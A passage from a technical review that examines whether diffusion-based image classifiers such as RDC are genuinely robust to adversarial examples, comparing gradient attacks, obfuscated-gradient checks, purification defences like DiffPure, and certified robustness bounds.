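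Like the flow models discussed earlier, a diffusion model can do very well in training while almost ignoring the label. Knowing the class reduces the number of bits needed to describe a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 0.035% at the likelihood that Zimmermann and colleagues' score-based classifier reached.

Classification depends entirely on this small part. For two classes A and B, the difference between the squared errors is

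‖D_A − x‖² − ‖D_B − x‖² = (D_A − D_B) · (D_A + D_B − 2x),

where D_A and D_B are the denoiser's outputs under the two labels. If the outputs are identical, the difference is zero, however accurate they are. If they differ, an error that both outputs share affects the decision only through its component along D_A − D_B, which is one direction out of 3,072. An error in only one of the outputs can affect the decision whatever its direction.

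The one-pixel example shows how large such an error must be to make the comparison favour the wrong class. At σ = 1, the expected squared error is 0.3² + 0.25 = 0.34 under the correct class, whose mean is +1, and 0.7² + 0.25 = 0.74 under the wrong one. If the correct class's denoiser always returns a value that is too high by b, its error becomes (0.3 + b)² + 0.25. This exceeds 0.74 when b is above 0.4, so the comparison at this noise level favours the wrong class. At σ = 0.1, a bias above 0.008 is enough. If both denoisers are too high by the same amount, the threshold at σ = 1 is 0.2, because with only one pixel the shared error must lie along the direction in which the classes differ.

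A bias too small to change the decision by itself still makes an attack easier. With exact denoisers, an attacker has to move the pixel from 0.4 to 0 to change the decision. A bias of b in the correct class's denoiser shifts the boundary at σ = 1 from 0 to b. If b is 0.3, the attacker only has to move the pixel from 0.4 to 0.3.

Such a flaw may barely change the training loss. Suppose that the pixel is one of 3,072 independent values, and that the others have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. The smallest possible error at σ = 1 is then 0.5 per value, or 1,536 in total. A bias of 0.4 in the one informative value adds 0.16 to that total, or about 0.01%. Training also measures errors only on noisy versions of real images, while an attacker can search for nearby inputs where the errors are larger.

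### When even the exact classifier is fragile

If a diffusion model had no errors, its classifier with likelihood weights would compute the exact Bayes probabilities and have the highest possible accuracy, but it might still be easy to attack. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, worked out when this happens.

If both classes are normal distributions with the same small spread in every direction, the boundary lies halfway between their means, and an attacker has to move an image half the distance between them. But suppose class A hardly varies in some direction and class B varies in every direction. A small step in that direction makes an image of A almost impossible under A but ordinary under B, so nearly every image of A lies close to the boundary.

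A one-pixel example demonstrates this. Suppose the pixel's value has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. The exact classifier chooses A when the value is within about 0.0304 of zero, and it is right 98.7% of the time. But an attacker who may change the value by 8/255, or 0.0314, can make the classifier assign every correctly classified example of A to B. As the gradient formula requires, the attack makes the example more probable under B, but only slightly.

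Richardson and Weiss tested the idea on 15 datasets of faces and digits, sampled from known probability models so that they could compute the exact classifier. An attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.3 to make it mistake male faces for female ones or the reverse, which visibly altered the face. When they added a component with a much larger spread to each class's model, the average change fell to 0.9, which was almost invisible. They concluded that even a classifier based on the true generative model "can be arbitrarily vulnerable".

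Their experiments also show that a classifier can be robust without modelling a density. On the datasets where the exact classifier was robust, convolutional networks were always vulnerable. For telling smiling from unsmiling faces, the average change needed to cause an error was 0.86 for the network, 2.23 for a nonlinear support vector machine and 3.14 for the exact classifier. The support vector machine is a discriminative method, trained to keep the boundary far from the training examples.

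*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives a more general upper bound on how robust any classifier can be when a smooth generative model produces the images.

Ignoring low noise levels can make a diffusion classifier more robust than the exact one. In the last one-pixel example, a classifier that counts only noise levels above σ = 0.5 assigns values within 0.50 of zero to A, so an attacker has to move an example of A much further. But it also assigns more than a third of class B to A, and its accuracy falls to about 81%. Practical diffusion classifiers often give low noise less weight than the likelihood does, so some of their robustness may come from departing from the exact probabilities, though it is unclear whether this happens with photographs.

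Because the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 is unknown, we can't say whether its exact Bayes classifier would be robust. The wide gaps between the dataset's classes show only that some classifier exists that is both accurate and robust on the images in the dataset.

### Which predictions hold

If learning to denoise makes the classifier robust, training the same network for another goal should remove the robustness. The results of the cross-entropy experiment are consistent with this prediction.

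A second prediction is that a successful attack should make an image look like a member of another class. But ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255 fooled the plain diffusion classifier on about 62% of the images it had classified correctly, and changes of that size rarely alter what a person sees. The trained classifier must therefore differ from the ideal one near many images, unless the ideal classifier is fragile too.

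A good score is also not sufficient for robust classification. The score-based classifier had strong likelihoods but no robustness, and the multi-head network matched the original in loss and image quality but classified poorly.

The evidence fits the narrower claim better that denoising training helps when the network learns accurate differences between the class scores, including at attacked images. Testing this would require running the same attack on diffusion models that differ in how accurately they learn these differences. Chen and colleagues expect a better class-conditional model to be more robust, but left building one to future work.

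## Could obfuscated gradients account for the measured robustness?

RDC's accuracy of 75.67% under ℓ∞ attacks was measured largely with gradient-based attacks, so it could be too high if those gradients are misleading. Chen and colleagues ran several checks and concluded that RDC does not obfuscate its gradients. But in their later paper on certified robustness, they wrote that the lack of a rigorous theory raised questions about whether experiments had overestimated the robustness of diffusion classifiers, and they set out to prove guarantees instead.

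The plain diffusion classifier and RDC have to be considered separately. Both classify by comparing denoising errors, but RDC first runs likelihood maximization, which makes its gradient much harder to compute.

### Attacking the plain classifier

An attacker can differentiate the plain classifier directly. For one noise draw ε at level σ, the gradient of the denoising error with respect to the image is

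∇‖D(x + σε; σ, y) − x‖² = 2 (J − I)ᵀ (D(x + σε; σ, y) − x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's outputs with respect to its inputs, and I is the identity matrix. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this gradient exactly. The errors at different noise levels add up, so the attacker can work through the levels one at a time and add up the gradients as well. DiffPure and the score-based classifier, by contrast, feed the network's output back into it many times, which produces a long chain of derivatives.

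The random noise disturbs the attack less than one might expect, because much of the randomness cancels when all classes share the same noisy images. In the one-pixel example with class means of +1 and −1, a pixel value of 0.4 and σ = 1, a single noise draw gives an error gradient of −0.3 − ε/2 under the first class and 0.7 − ε/2 under the second. Each gradient varies with ε, but the difference between them is always 1, and only the difference affects the decision. Averaging over many noise levels removes more of the randomness. Chen and colleagues found that sharing the noise between classes made their classifier neither more accurate nor more robust, probably because averaging had already removed most of the randomness.

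They measured the remaining randomness by computing the gradient ten times for each of 100 images and comparing the results. The cosine similarity between two runs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.985. If each gradient is a fixed vector plus independent noise, a single gradient points within about 7 degrees of the average over many runs, so an attacker gains little by averaging several gradients.

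The ℓ∞ attack also fooled the plain classifier on most images. The noise alone does not stop the attack, since the network trained with cross-entropy used the same kind of noise and had 0% robust accuracy. Obfuscated gradients therefore probably do not explain the plain classifier's 35.94% robust accuracy, although a better search for adversarial examples could still lower it.

### Differentiating through likelihood maximization

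Likelihood maximization is itself a gradient search. If we ignore the scaling, the running total and the clipping, one step turns the image x into

x̂ = x − c ∇L(x),

where L is the unconditional denoising error and c the step size. To see how a small change in x affects x̂, the attacker has to differentiate this expression, which gives

I − c H(x),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. With five steps, the result is a product of five such matrices, each evaluated at a different image.

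BPDA replaces the whole product with I. The attacker then treats the defender's adjustment as fixed, although it depends on the perturbation. This approximation is good if the second derivatives are small, and it is exact for any pixel value that the clipping holds at the edge of the permitted range, because that value is x plus or minus 8/255.

Chen and colleagues tested the approximation by also attacking RDC with exact gradients. This requires second derivatives, which take so much memory that the researchers could use only one step of likelihood maximization instead of RDC's usual five. The table shows the results of all their attacks on RDC, in per cent, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The Lagrange and feature-matching attacks are explained below.

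| Steps of likelihood maximization | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90.71 |
| 1 | BPDA | 69.92 |
| 1 | Exact gradient | 69.53 |
| 5 | None | 89.85 |
| 5 | BPDA | 75.67 |
| 5 | Lagrange, best of three | 77.54 |
| 5 | Feature matching with AutoAttack's usual losses | 86.72 |
| 5 | Feature matching alone | 90.04 |

With one step, the two attacks left RDC correct on 356 and 358 of the 512 images. This difference is negligible, so BPDA was about as strong as this exact-gradient attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that BPDA is sufficient for evaluating RDC.

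The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Errors in the approximation can build up over five steps, because each step starts from an image that the previous one has already changed. Under BPDA, going from one step to five raises accuracy by 5.75 points, or about 29 images. The extra steps may make RDC harder to fool or make BPDA's gradient less accurate, and the published results fit both explanations.

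The two attacks might also have been equally weak for different reasons. The exact gradient includes second derivatives at a randomly chosen noise level, and these could vary a lot between draws. Chen and colleagues don't report how much they varied or whether the exact attack averaged over several draws.

Still, 69.53% is a better-supported figure for RDC than 75.67%, because it comes from an attack that fully accounted for likelihood maximization. It is also far above the plain classifier's 35.94%, though the comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues measured the 35.94% with the original, slower diffusion network.

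### Consistency and size of the gradients

Chen and colleagues also applied the cosine-similarity test to other defences. They describe DiffPure's gradients as more than 640 times as random as those of the plain classifier and RDC, apparently meaning that an attacker would have to average more than 640 draws to get equally consistent gradients. DiffPure's gradients were also about 16 times as random as those of likelihood maximization followed by an ordinary network. By the same calculation as before, two single gradients would have a similarity of about 0.1 for DiffPure and about 0.6 for likelihood maximization with an ordinary network.

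This is good evidence that RDC does not have the stochastic kind of obfuscated gradients, but it can't rule out the shattered kind, where gradients are consistent but wrong. For five-step RDC, this test presumably used BPDA gradients, since exact ones did not fit in memory. If BPDA leaves out something important, it does so in every run, so the ten results will still agree.

The test with EOT has the same limitation. On the first 64 test images, RDC's accuracy was 68.75%, or 44 images, whether the attack averaged its gradient over one, five or ten draws. Averaging removes only random errors, so systematic ones could remain. The sample is also small. Seeing no change among the 44 surviving images would not be very surprising even if averaging made RDC misclassify up to about 7% of the images that survive the attack without it.

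A third check looked for vanishing gradients. The average absolute value of the gradient was 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ for Chen and colleagues' method and between 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for four adversarially trained networks, so the method's gradients are not vanishing in general. But they can still be near zero on individual images, which would matter most for the images on which the attack failed. A breakdown by image would have been more informative.

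All of these checks concern the gradient, not the final answer. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that judging a randomised defence on a single run is statistically invalid, because an attacked image may fool it on one run and not on the next. Chen and colleagues don't report how often RDC changes its answer when it classifies the same attacked image again.

### Attacks that were weaker than expected

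Some of the attacks in the table did so badly that they provide little evidence of robustness. The clearest case is feature matching, which Tramèr and colleagues recommended for attacking defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The attacker picks an image of another class and tries to give the attacked image the same class scores as that image. If this succeeded, RDC would choose the other class. But RDC classified 461 of the 512 images correctly, one more than without an attack.

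An attack that can always leave an image unchanged should not raise accuracy, so the extra image is presumably due to the randomness in RDC. The attack evidently fell far short of its goal. Matching ten scores at once may be too hard within 8/255, or the search may have failed for another reason. The attack's loss before and after the search would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. Combining feature matching with AutoAttack's usual losses left accuracy at 86.72%, 11 points higher than under BPDA, so adding feature matching mostly hindered the attack.

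The Lagrange attack is better suited to RDC. An adversarial example that already has a low unconditional denoising error may pass through likelihood maximization almost untouched. The attacker therefore minimizes

log p(y | x) + l · L(x),

where y is the true class and l determines how much the denoising error counts. Chen and colleagues ran the attack with l = 0, 1 and 10 and counted an image as broken if any of the three runs succeeded. RDC's accuracy was 77.54%, which is 1.87 points higher than under BPDA.

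This is odd, because l = 0 removes the second term and leaves the ordinary cross-entropy attack, and the best of the three runs can't be weaker than the l = 0 run alone. Unless the difference of about ten images is due to chance, the BPDA result must include something that the Lagrange runs lacked, perhaps the other losses in AutoAttack. The runs with l = 1 and l = 10 seem to have added little. Two nonzero weights are few to try, since the two terms may be on very different scales, and too large a weight makes the attacker preserve the image instead of changing its class.

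Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that the Lagrange attack is no more effective than BPDA. But an attacker can use both, so the share of images that survive both attacks is more relevant. The paper doesn't report this combined accuracy. RDC misclassified 52 images without an attack. Of the images it had classified correctly, BPDA broke about 73 and the Lagrange attack broke 63. If the two attacks had broken entirely different images, the combined accuracy would be 63%. Attacks usually succeed on many of the same images, so it is probably much closer to the 75.67% measured under BPDA alone.

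StAdv did not lower the plain classifier's accuracy at all, which is another warning sign. ℓ∞ attacks fooled the same classifier on most images using the same kind of gradient, so gradients of that kind should also be useful for StAdv.

### Missing sanity checks

Researchers have several simple ways to check whether an attack is working. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of obfuscated gradients, and Carlini and colleagues give a longer guide in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The published evaluation of RDC omits most of these checks.

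The most useful test for obfuscated gradients would be to raise the limit on the perturbation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. If RDC's accuracy under an attack stays much higher than that at this limit, the attack must be failing. Chen and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, so we don't know whether their attacks would pass this test.

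Testing RDC at intermediate perturbation limits would also help. At 16/255, likelihood maximization could undo at most half of the largest permitted change, so RDC's accuracy should fall sharply. If it barely fell, that would be a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, as it was for Mei and colleagues' classifier under PGD.

Attacks that don't use gradients can also reveal misleading gradients. Chen and colleagues ran one such attack, Square Attack, as part of AutoAttack, but they report only AutoAttack's combined result. That result doesn't show whether Square Attack broke many images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, which would be a sign of obfuscated gradients. They also don't compare a single gradient step with many steps or report whether accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped.

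An additional test that would take little compute is to reuse adversarial examples from the plain classifier. Its gradients are exact and its accuracy under attack is 35.94%, so one could run the attacked images through RDC and count how many it misclassifies. If some of them fooled RDC where BPDA had not, this would show that BPDA was failing to find some adversarial examples.

Failing any of these checks would be strong evidence against the reported figures, but the warning by Popovic and colleagues implies that passing them all would not prove that RDC is robust.

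### How much does randomness contribute?

The two versions of likelihood maximization, with random or averaged noise levels, follow the same gradient on average, but the averaged version estimates it more accurately. If the defense worked only by making the image more probable, the averaged version should protect a classifier at least as well as the random one.

With an ordinary network behind it, the opposite happens, and accuracy under BPDA drops from 71.68% with random levels to 2.34% with averaged ones. The protection therefore comes almost entirely from the randomness, but randomness can help in two very different ways.

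Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that randomness smooths the classifier. The network receives almost the same adjusted image every time with averaged levels, but many different ones with random levels, so an attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most of them. Such perturbations may be rare, in which case the protection is real. Alternatively, effective perturbations may exist, but the noisy gradients don't lead the attacker to them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree on how to treat randomness when evaluating diffusion-based defences.

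Chen and colleagues deny that randomness hindered their evaluation and say they accounted for it by applying EOT 100 times. But they used those 100 draws to measure gradient similarity, not in an attack. Consistent gradients after averaging would show that an attack that averaged over 100 draws is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Randomness matters much less with a diffusion classifier, where the averaged version already reaches 73.24%, compared with 80.07% for random levels.

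The 2.34% result is also indirect evidence for RDC. In that experiment, BPDA treated averaged likelihood maximization as if it left the image unchanged, and this approximation was accurate enough to fool the ordinary network behind it almost every time. Under the same approximation, the diffusion classifier kept 73.24% accuracy. If averaged likelihood maximization made BPDA's gradients useless in general, it should have protected the ordinary network too.

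This argument has a gap, because a rough gradient is usually enough to fool an ordinary network, while a diffusion classifier may require a more accurate one, especially since it relies on the same kind of diffusion model as likelihood maximization. A perturbation that confuses the classifier is likely to raise the denoising error, and likelihood maximization then adjusts the input to lower it. BPDA ignores this adjustment, which may matter much more for RDC than for an ordinary network. The averaged version removes most of the suspicion about randomness but leaves open whether BPDA's gradient is accurate.

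### Does BPDA suit likelihood maximization?

BPDA works well on some image-cleaning methods and poorly on others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared eight such methods, each followed by the same ordinary network. They made adversarial examples using a fast diffusion-based cleaner as a stand-in, then ran them unchanged through each defence. Every attack used the same 500 images and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

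BPDA with EOT fooled the network on 77.6% of images after a filter that averages neighbouring pixels, 54.2% after JPEG compression, and only 15.8% after DiffPure. When the attack instead computed gradients through the stand-in, its success rate against DiffPure rose to 63.6%. Most of DiffPure's apparent strength against BPDA therefore came from BPDA's gradient approximation.

To explain this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked at how each method changes an unaltered image. Filters and JPEG compression change it little, so it is reasonable to approximate them as leaving the image unchanged. Diffusion-based methods alter the image's structure more, so the approximation fits them badly. One diffusion-based method, SSNI, is an exception to the pattern, since BPDA succeeded against it on 64.0% of images, a higher rate than against JPEG compression.

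The gap between Chen and colleagues' two figures for DiffPure supports the same conclusion. The figure is 44.53% with exact gradients and 53.52% with what seems to be their default BPDA attack.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test likelihood maximization, but their explanation would put it somewhere in between. The method uses a diffusion model but can't change any pixel value by more than 8/255, whereas DiffPure has no such limit. Its output therefore stays close to the input image, which seems to favour BPDA.

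But BPDA requires the defence's derivative to be close to that of the identity function, and a small change in the image doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a defence replaces a pixel value x with x + 0.03 sin(100x). This moves the value by at most 0.03, which is less than 8/255. The derivative is 1 + 3 cos(100x), which ranges from −2 to 4, but BPDA uses 1 everywhere. Where the derivative is negative, BPDA would push the pixel in the wrong direction. Likelihood maximization could behave like this if the denoising error changes steeply and irregularly near the image.

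Direct evidence suggests that obfuscated gradients sometimes account for the measured robustness. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) attacked five-step likelihood maximization in front of an ordinary network and found 55.27% accuracy under BPDA but 17.99% under PGD with exact gradients. With adversarially trained networks, however, BPDA was the stronger attack. BPDA's effectiveness therefore depends on the classifier behind likelihood maximization, and neither result can be assumed to hold for a diffusion classifier.

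These results do undermine Chen and colleagues' argument that a test with one step justifies using BPDA for five. They also show that memory need not prevent an exact attack on all five steps. The attacker can compute the classifier's gradient at the adjusted image, then carry it back through the steps one at a time, multiplying it at each step by that step's matrix of second derivatives. This multiplication doesn't require storing the matrix. Wang, Fu and colleagues used this technique for likelihood maximization. Because the diffusion classifier's gradient is directly available, the same procedure should work for RDC, though it would take more computation. Running it with enough random draws and at several perturbation limits would be the most direct way to measure how much of RDC's 75.67% depends on BPDA.

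## What do the attacks on diffusion purification imply for diffusion classifiers?

The published results for RDC come from the group that designed it, but several other groups have attacked diffusion purification, which relies on the same kind of diffusion model. Most of them attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 71% to about 45% as the attacks improved, and below 20% when researchers also scored it more strictly. RDC's first step, likelihood maximization, is also a random purifier, so weak attacks or lenient scoring could have inflated RDC's results too.

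### How DiffPure works

DiffPure adds noise to an image, stopping long before the image disappears, then removes the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should hide the attacker's pattern while leaving enough of the picture to recover. On CIFAR-10, its standard deviation is about five times the largest change that the 8/255 limit allows, and removing it takes 100 steps. *ADBM* reports that adding more noise made DiffPure steadily more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

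DiffPure draws random noise at the start and again at every denoising step, so the same image can come out differently each time, and the classifier may give it a different label.

### Better gradients

To attack DiffPure with exact gradients, an attacker has to differentiate through all 100 steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards to get the gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

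Lee and Kim instead differentiated through a shortened process that removes the same noise in fewer steps. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 noise draws. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) stored only the intermediate images and recomputed each denoising step when they needed its gradient. They also added a loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from the noised images at the same noise level, to give the attack a useful signal in the middle of the process. Kassis and colleagues later used exact gradients without this extra loss and got a similar result.

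The table lists accuracy in per cent under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, with each attacked image scored on a single run.

| Study | Gradients | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | AutoAttack | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | PGD with EOT | 46.84 |
| Kang and colleagues | Recomputed step by step | Extra loss at intermediate steps | 45.31 |
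| Chen and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack | 44.53 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | 48.05 |

The last four results are too close to rank. The studies used different samples of images and sometimes different classifiers with DiffPure, and even with 512 images the margin of error is about ±4 points.

Exact gradients are also easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues found that rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. At DiffPure's usual settings, the error was as large as the gradient. They also found that the code for DiffHammer, an attack by Wang, Fu and colleagues, computed gradients for large denoising steps at images produced by small ones. They say that Kang and colleagues used the adjoint method against DiffPure despite having a way to avoid it.

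Using too few noise draws can also weaken an attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 20 steps of PGD against DiffPure in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. Accuracy was 69.04% when each gradient used one draw and 55.96% when it was averaged over ten. Earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20 draws, but Kassis and colleagues found that the gradients kept getting more consistent up to about 64.

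### Scoring a random defence

Scoring each image once does not show how often the defence would fail if the attacker tried again. If a classifier gets an attacked image wrong with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it gets the image right n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of an error per run | Correct on 1 run | Correct on all 10 | Correct on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
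| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost never |

Worst-case accuracy over n runs is the share of images that the classifier gets right on every run. It depends on both the average error rate and how the errors are spread across images. For example, a classifier that is always right on half the images and always wrong on the rest has a worst-case accuracy of 50% for any n. A classifier with an independent 50% chance of being right on each image in each run has the same average accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy over ten runs is about 0.1%.

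Even without an attack, DiffPure's errors depend partly on the image and partly on chance. Wang, Fu and colleagues measured 90.98% average accuracy on unaltered images, but DiffPure classified only 76.56% of the images correctly on all ten runs. If every image had the same error rate, it would have classified 39% correctly on all ten. Under attack, DiffPure misclassified 46.3% of the images on some of the ten runs but not all.

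Worst-case accuracy is a suitable measure when an attacker can retry and needs to succeed only once, as with face login. It is less suitable when the attacker gets only one attempt.

Under this kind of scoring, Wang, Fu and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66%. Their attack, DiffHammer, addresses a weakness of averaged gradients. For example, a defence might make one of two random choices, where brightening the image fools it after one choice and darkening the image fools it after the other. The two gradients cancel and the average gives no direction, although either change alone would succeed half the time. DiffHammer estimates which random choices are vulnerable to the same change and gives their gradients more weight.

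Using corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues reached 17.19% on 256 images with ordinary AutoAttack and 10.16% when they reran DiffHammer. They don't consider the gap a real advantage, because the two attacks differed by only three images with DiffPure scored by majority vote.

These results can't be compared directly with the 71.29% reported in the DiffPure paper, because the scoring is different. Kassis and colleagues tested ten runs at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error, so a single image could face 1,000 runs. An image with an error rate of only 0.1% would fail at least once in 1,000 runs 63% of the time, even if the attack had no effect. Such rare errors probably didn't affect the result much, though, because testing 128 runs per step instead of ten gave 17.58%, which is no lower. However, that experiment also used more draws per gradient.

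A majority vote over several runs is a fairer test of whether an attack defeats the defence as a whole. DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45% with ten runs per vote and 47.72% with 128. Voting helps because the majority can be right even when some runs are wrong. If each run has a 30% error rate, eleven runs are all correct only 2% of the time, but the majority is correct 92% of the time.

Kassis and colleagues then dropped the ℓ∞ limit and used a low-frequency attack, which changes neighbouring pixels together so that random noise is less likely to hide the pattern. The attack instead limits how different the original and altered images look, as measured by a neural network. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs.

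### Does the diffusion model fail, or the classifier behind it?

Researchers had often explained DiffPure's robustness by saying that denoising returns an attacked image to the set of realistic images. Kassis and colleagues object that the network that estimates the score can be attacked too. Let z be the cleaned image and p(z | x) the probability that cleaning x produces z. The probability of a wrong label is

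Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | z) p(z | x) dz.

Only p(z | x) depends on the input x, so the gradient that the attacker follows is

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | z) ∇p(z | x) dz.

The attack can therefore succeed only by making the diffusion model more likely to produce cleaned images that the classifier mislabels. The attacker does this by changing only the inputs that the score model receives at each step. The model's weights stay fixed, although Kassis and colleagues describe the attacker as optimizing them.

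The formula is correct, but it would hold for any random preprocessing method, and it doesn't specify how much the cleaned image has to change for an attack to succeed. The attacker might have to make a cat look like a dog, or a faint pattern that survives cleaning might be enough. Chen and colleagues observed the latter in their tests, where the diffusion model left some of the perturbation in attacked images but didn't turn them into images of a different class. They therefore blamed the ordinary classifier behind DiffPure.

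This disagreement matters for diffusion classifiers because they have no separate discriminative network, so they should avoid the problem if that network is the only weak part. Under the same group's ℓ∞ attacks, however, the plain diffusion classifier was less accurate than DiffPure, though it was slightly more accurate under their ℓ2 attacks. An attacker can evidently fool a diffusion model directly, as Kassis and colleagues argue, even if the ordinary classifier accounts for part of DiffPure's weakness.

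### Randomness and compression

Liu and colleagues tested how much of purification's robustness comes from randomness by telling the attacker some or all of the random draws in advance. They compared two versions of DiffPure, one with noise throughout and one with noise only at the start. Each version lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew all its draws. When the attacker knew only the draws at the start, the version with noise throughout kept much of its robustness. Liu and colleagues concluded that purification mainly keeps the attacker from finding the best attack direction and does little to remove the perturbation.

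*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment. A purifier built on a standard diffusion model had 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% when the attack averaged its gradients. When the attack used the same random draws as the test, accuracy fell to 23.7%. Perturbations optimized for two different sets of draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, so a perturbation that works for one set is a poor guide to what works for another. Perturbations found by averaging gradients were slightly closer to the best perturbation for a given set of draws, but the similarity was still only 0.17.

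An attacker normally doesn't know the draws, so 23.7% is not the purifier's robust accuracy under the usual threat model. It shows how much protection is left without the randomness. The paper attributes this remainder to compression, which it measures by the ratio

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where f is the purifier with its random draws fixed and δ a small random perturbation. A ratio of 0.2 means that cleaning shrinks the difference between two nearby images to a fifth. Three versions of the purifier had ratios of 0.281, 0.231 and 0.195, and their accuracies with known draws were 10.9%, 23.7% and 34.9%. Purification didn't bring attacked images closer to the originals, however. With the standard version, the average ℓ2 distance to the original grew from 1.08 to 3.64. Cleaning moves all nearby images to a new place but brings them closer to each other.

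The learned score explains the compression. If a pixel's values are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, its score is −(x − m)/v. Adding h times the score to x gives x − h(x − m)/v, so the step multiplies the difference between two nearby values by 1 − h/v. With h = 0.1, this factor is 0.9 if v = 1 but only 0.2 if v = 0.125. The score therefore shrinks perturbations most in directions where real images hardly vary. This is some of the best evidence that a learned score gives real protection, but the protection in these experiments was much weaker than the accuracy under ordinary attacks had suggested.

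### What carries over to diffusion classifiers

Likelihood maximization is the part of RDC most like DiffPure, because it also changes the image using a diffusion model and random noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested it with an ordinary network classifying the changed images. Without an attack, average accuracy was 87.77%, but worst-case accuracy, the share of images classified correctly on all ten runs, was only 74.61%. At half the usual ℓ∞ limit, PGD reduced average accuracy to 40.55% and worst-case accuracy to 20.90%. DiffPure did better in the same test, with 69.80% and 41.02%, although the faulty gradients that Kassis and colleagues found probably exaggerate its advantage.

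Chen and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking, with their own method, likelihood maximization, above DiffPure. But they attacked DiffPure with exact gradients and likelihood maximization with BPDA's approximate gradients, which probably favoured their method. Likelihood maximization alone doesn't seem to be a strong defence.

The plain diffusion classifier behind RDC is much less random than purification. Its gradients on two runs have a cosine similarity of about 0.985, compared with 0.08 between perturbations for purification. These are different measurements, but the gap is very large. The classifier also averages errors over many noise levels before it decides, which should make its answers more stable than a single run of DiffPure, much as a majority vote does. Randomness therefore probably explains little of the plain classifier's robustness, but it could explain more of RDC's.

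Compression doesn't protect a diffusion classifier in the same way, because the classifier compares the denoised image with the attacked image itself. Suppose the denoiser's outputs D_A and D_B under two class labels both move by Jδ when the attacker adds δ to the image. The difference between their squared errors then changes by

2 (D_A − D_B) · (Jδ − δ).

If the denoiser removes the perturbation completely, Jδ is zero, but the term −δ remains in full. The classifier is protected only if δ has a small component along D_A − D_B, the direction in which the two classes' predictions differ. Compression could still help RDC through likelihood maximization, which also moves nearby images towards more probable ones, but the compression study didn't test this.

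The table compares the tests on DiffPure with those that Chen and colleagues report for their two classifiers.

| Test | DiffPure | Plain diffusion classifier | RDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Yes | Yes | Only with one step of likelihood maximization |
| Attack averages over noise draws | Up to 128 draws | Not reported | Up to 10 draws, on 64 images |
| Repeated runs on each attacked image | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
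| Attacker knows the random draws | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Low-frequency attack | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

Without repeated runs, RDC's worst-case accuracy is uncertain. If its 75.67% is the average chance of classifying an attacked image correctly, its worst-case accuracy over ten runs could be anywhere from 6%, if every image has the same error rate, to 75.67%, if the errors always fall on the same images. The diffusion classifier's stable gradients suggest that the true value is well above 6%. Researchers could measure it without a new attack by classifying the attacked images from the original experiment nine more times.

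## What can be proved about their robustness?

All the robustness figures for diffusion classifiers so far come from attacks, so they can only overstate the true value. A proof shows that no change of a stated size can alter the classifier's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a proof that the correct answer won't change. *DiffSmooth* (2023) describes this kind of certificate as a lower bound on accuracy that holds for any attack algorithm. Obfuscated gradients can't inflate it, because computing it doesn't involve an attack. A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack.

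In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen and colleagues proved very weak robustness guarantees for the plain diffusion classifier and much stronger ones for a modified version.

### A limit on how fast the scores can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L·d. If every class score has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who moves the input by d can lower the top score by at most L·d and raise the runner-up's by at most L·d. When the top score leads by a gap G, the attacker must therefore move the input by at least G/(2L) to change the decision.

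An ordinary network can react very steeply to small changes, so its constant is usually too large to be useful. A diffusion classifier averages its errors over random noise, and this limits the steepness of the average at each noise level σ:

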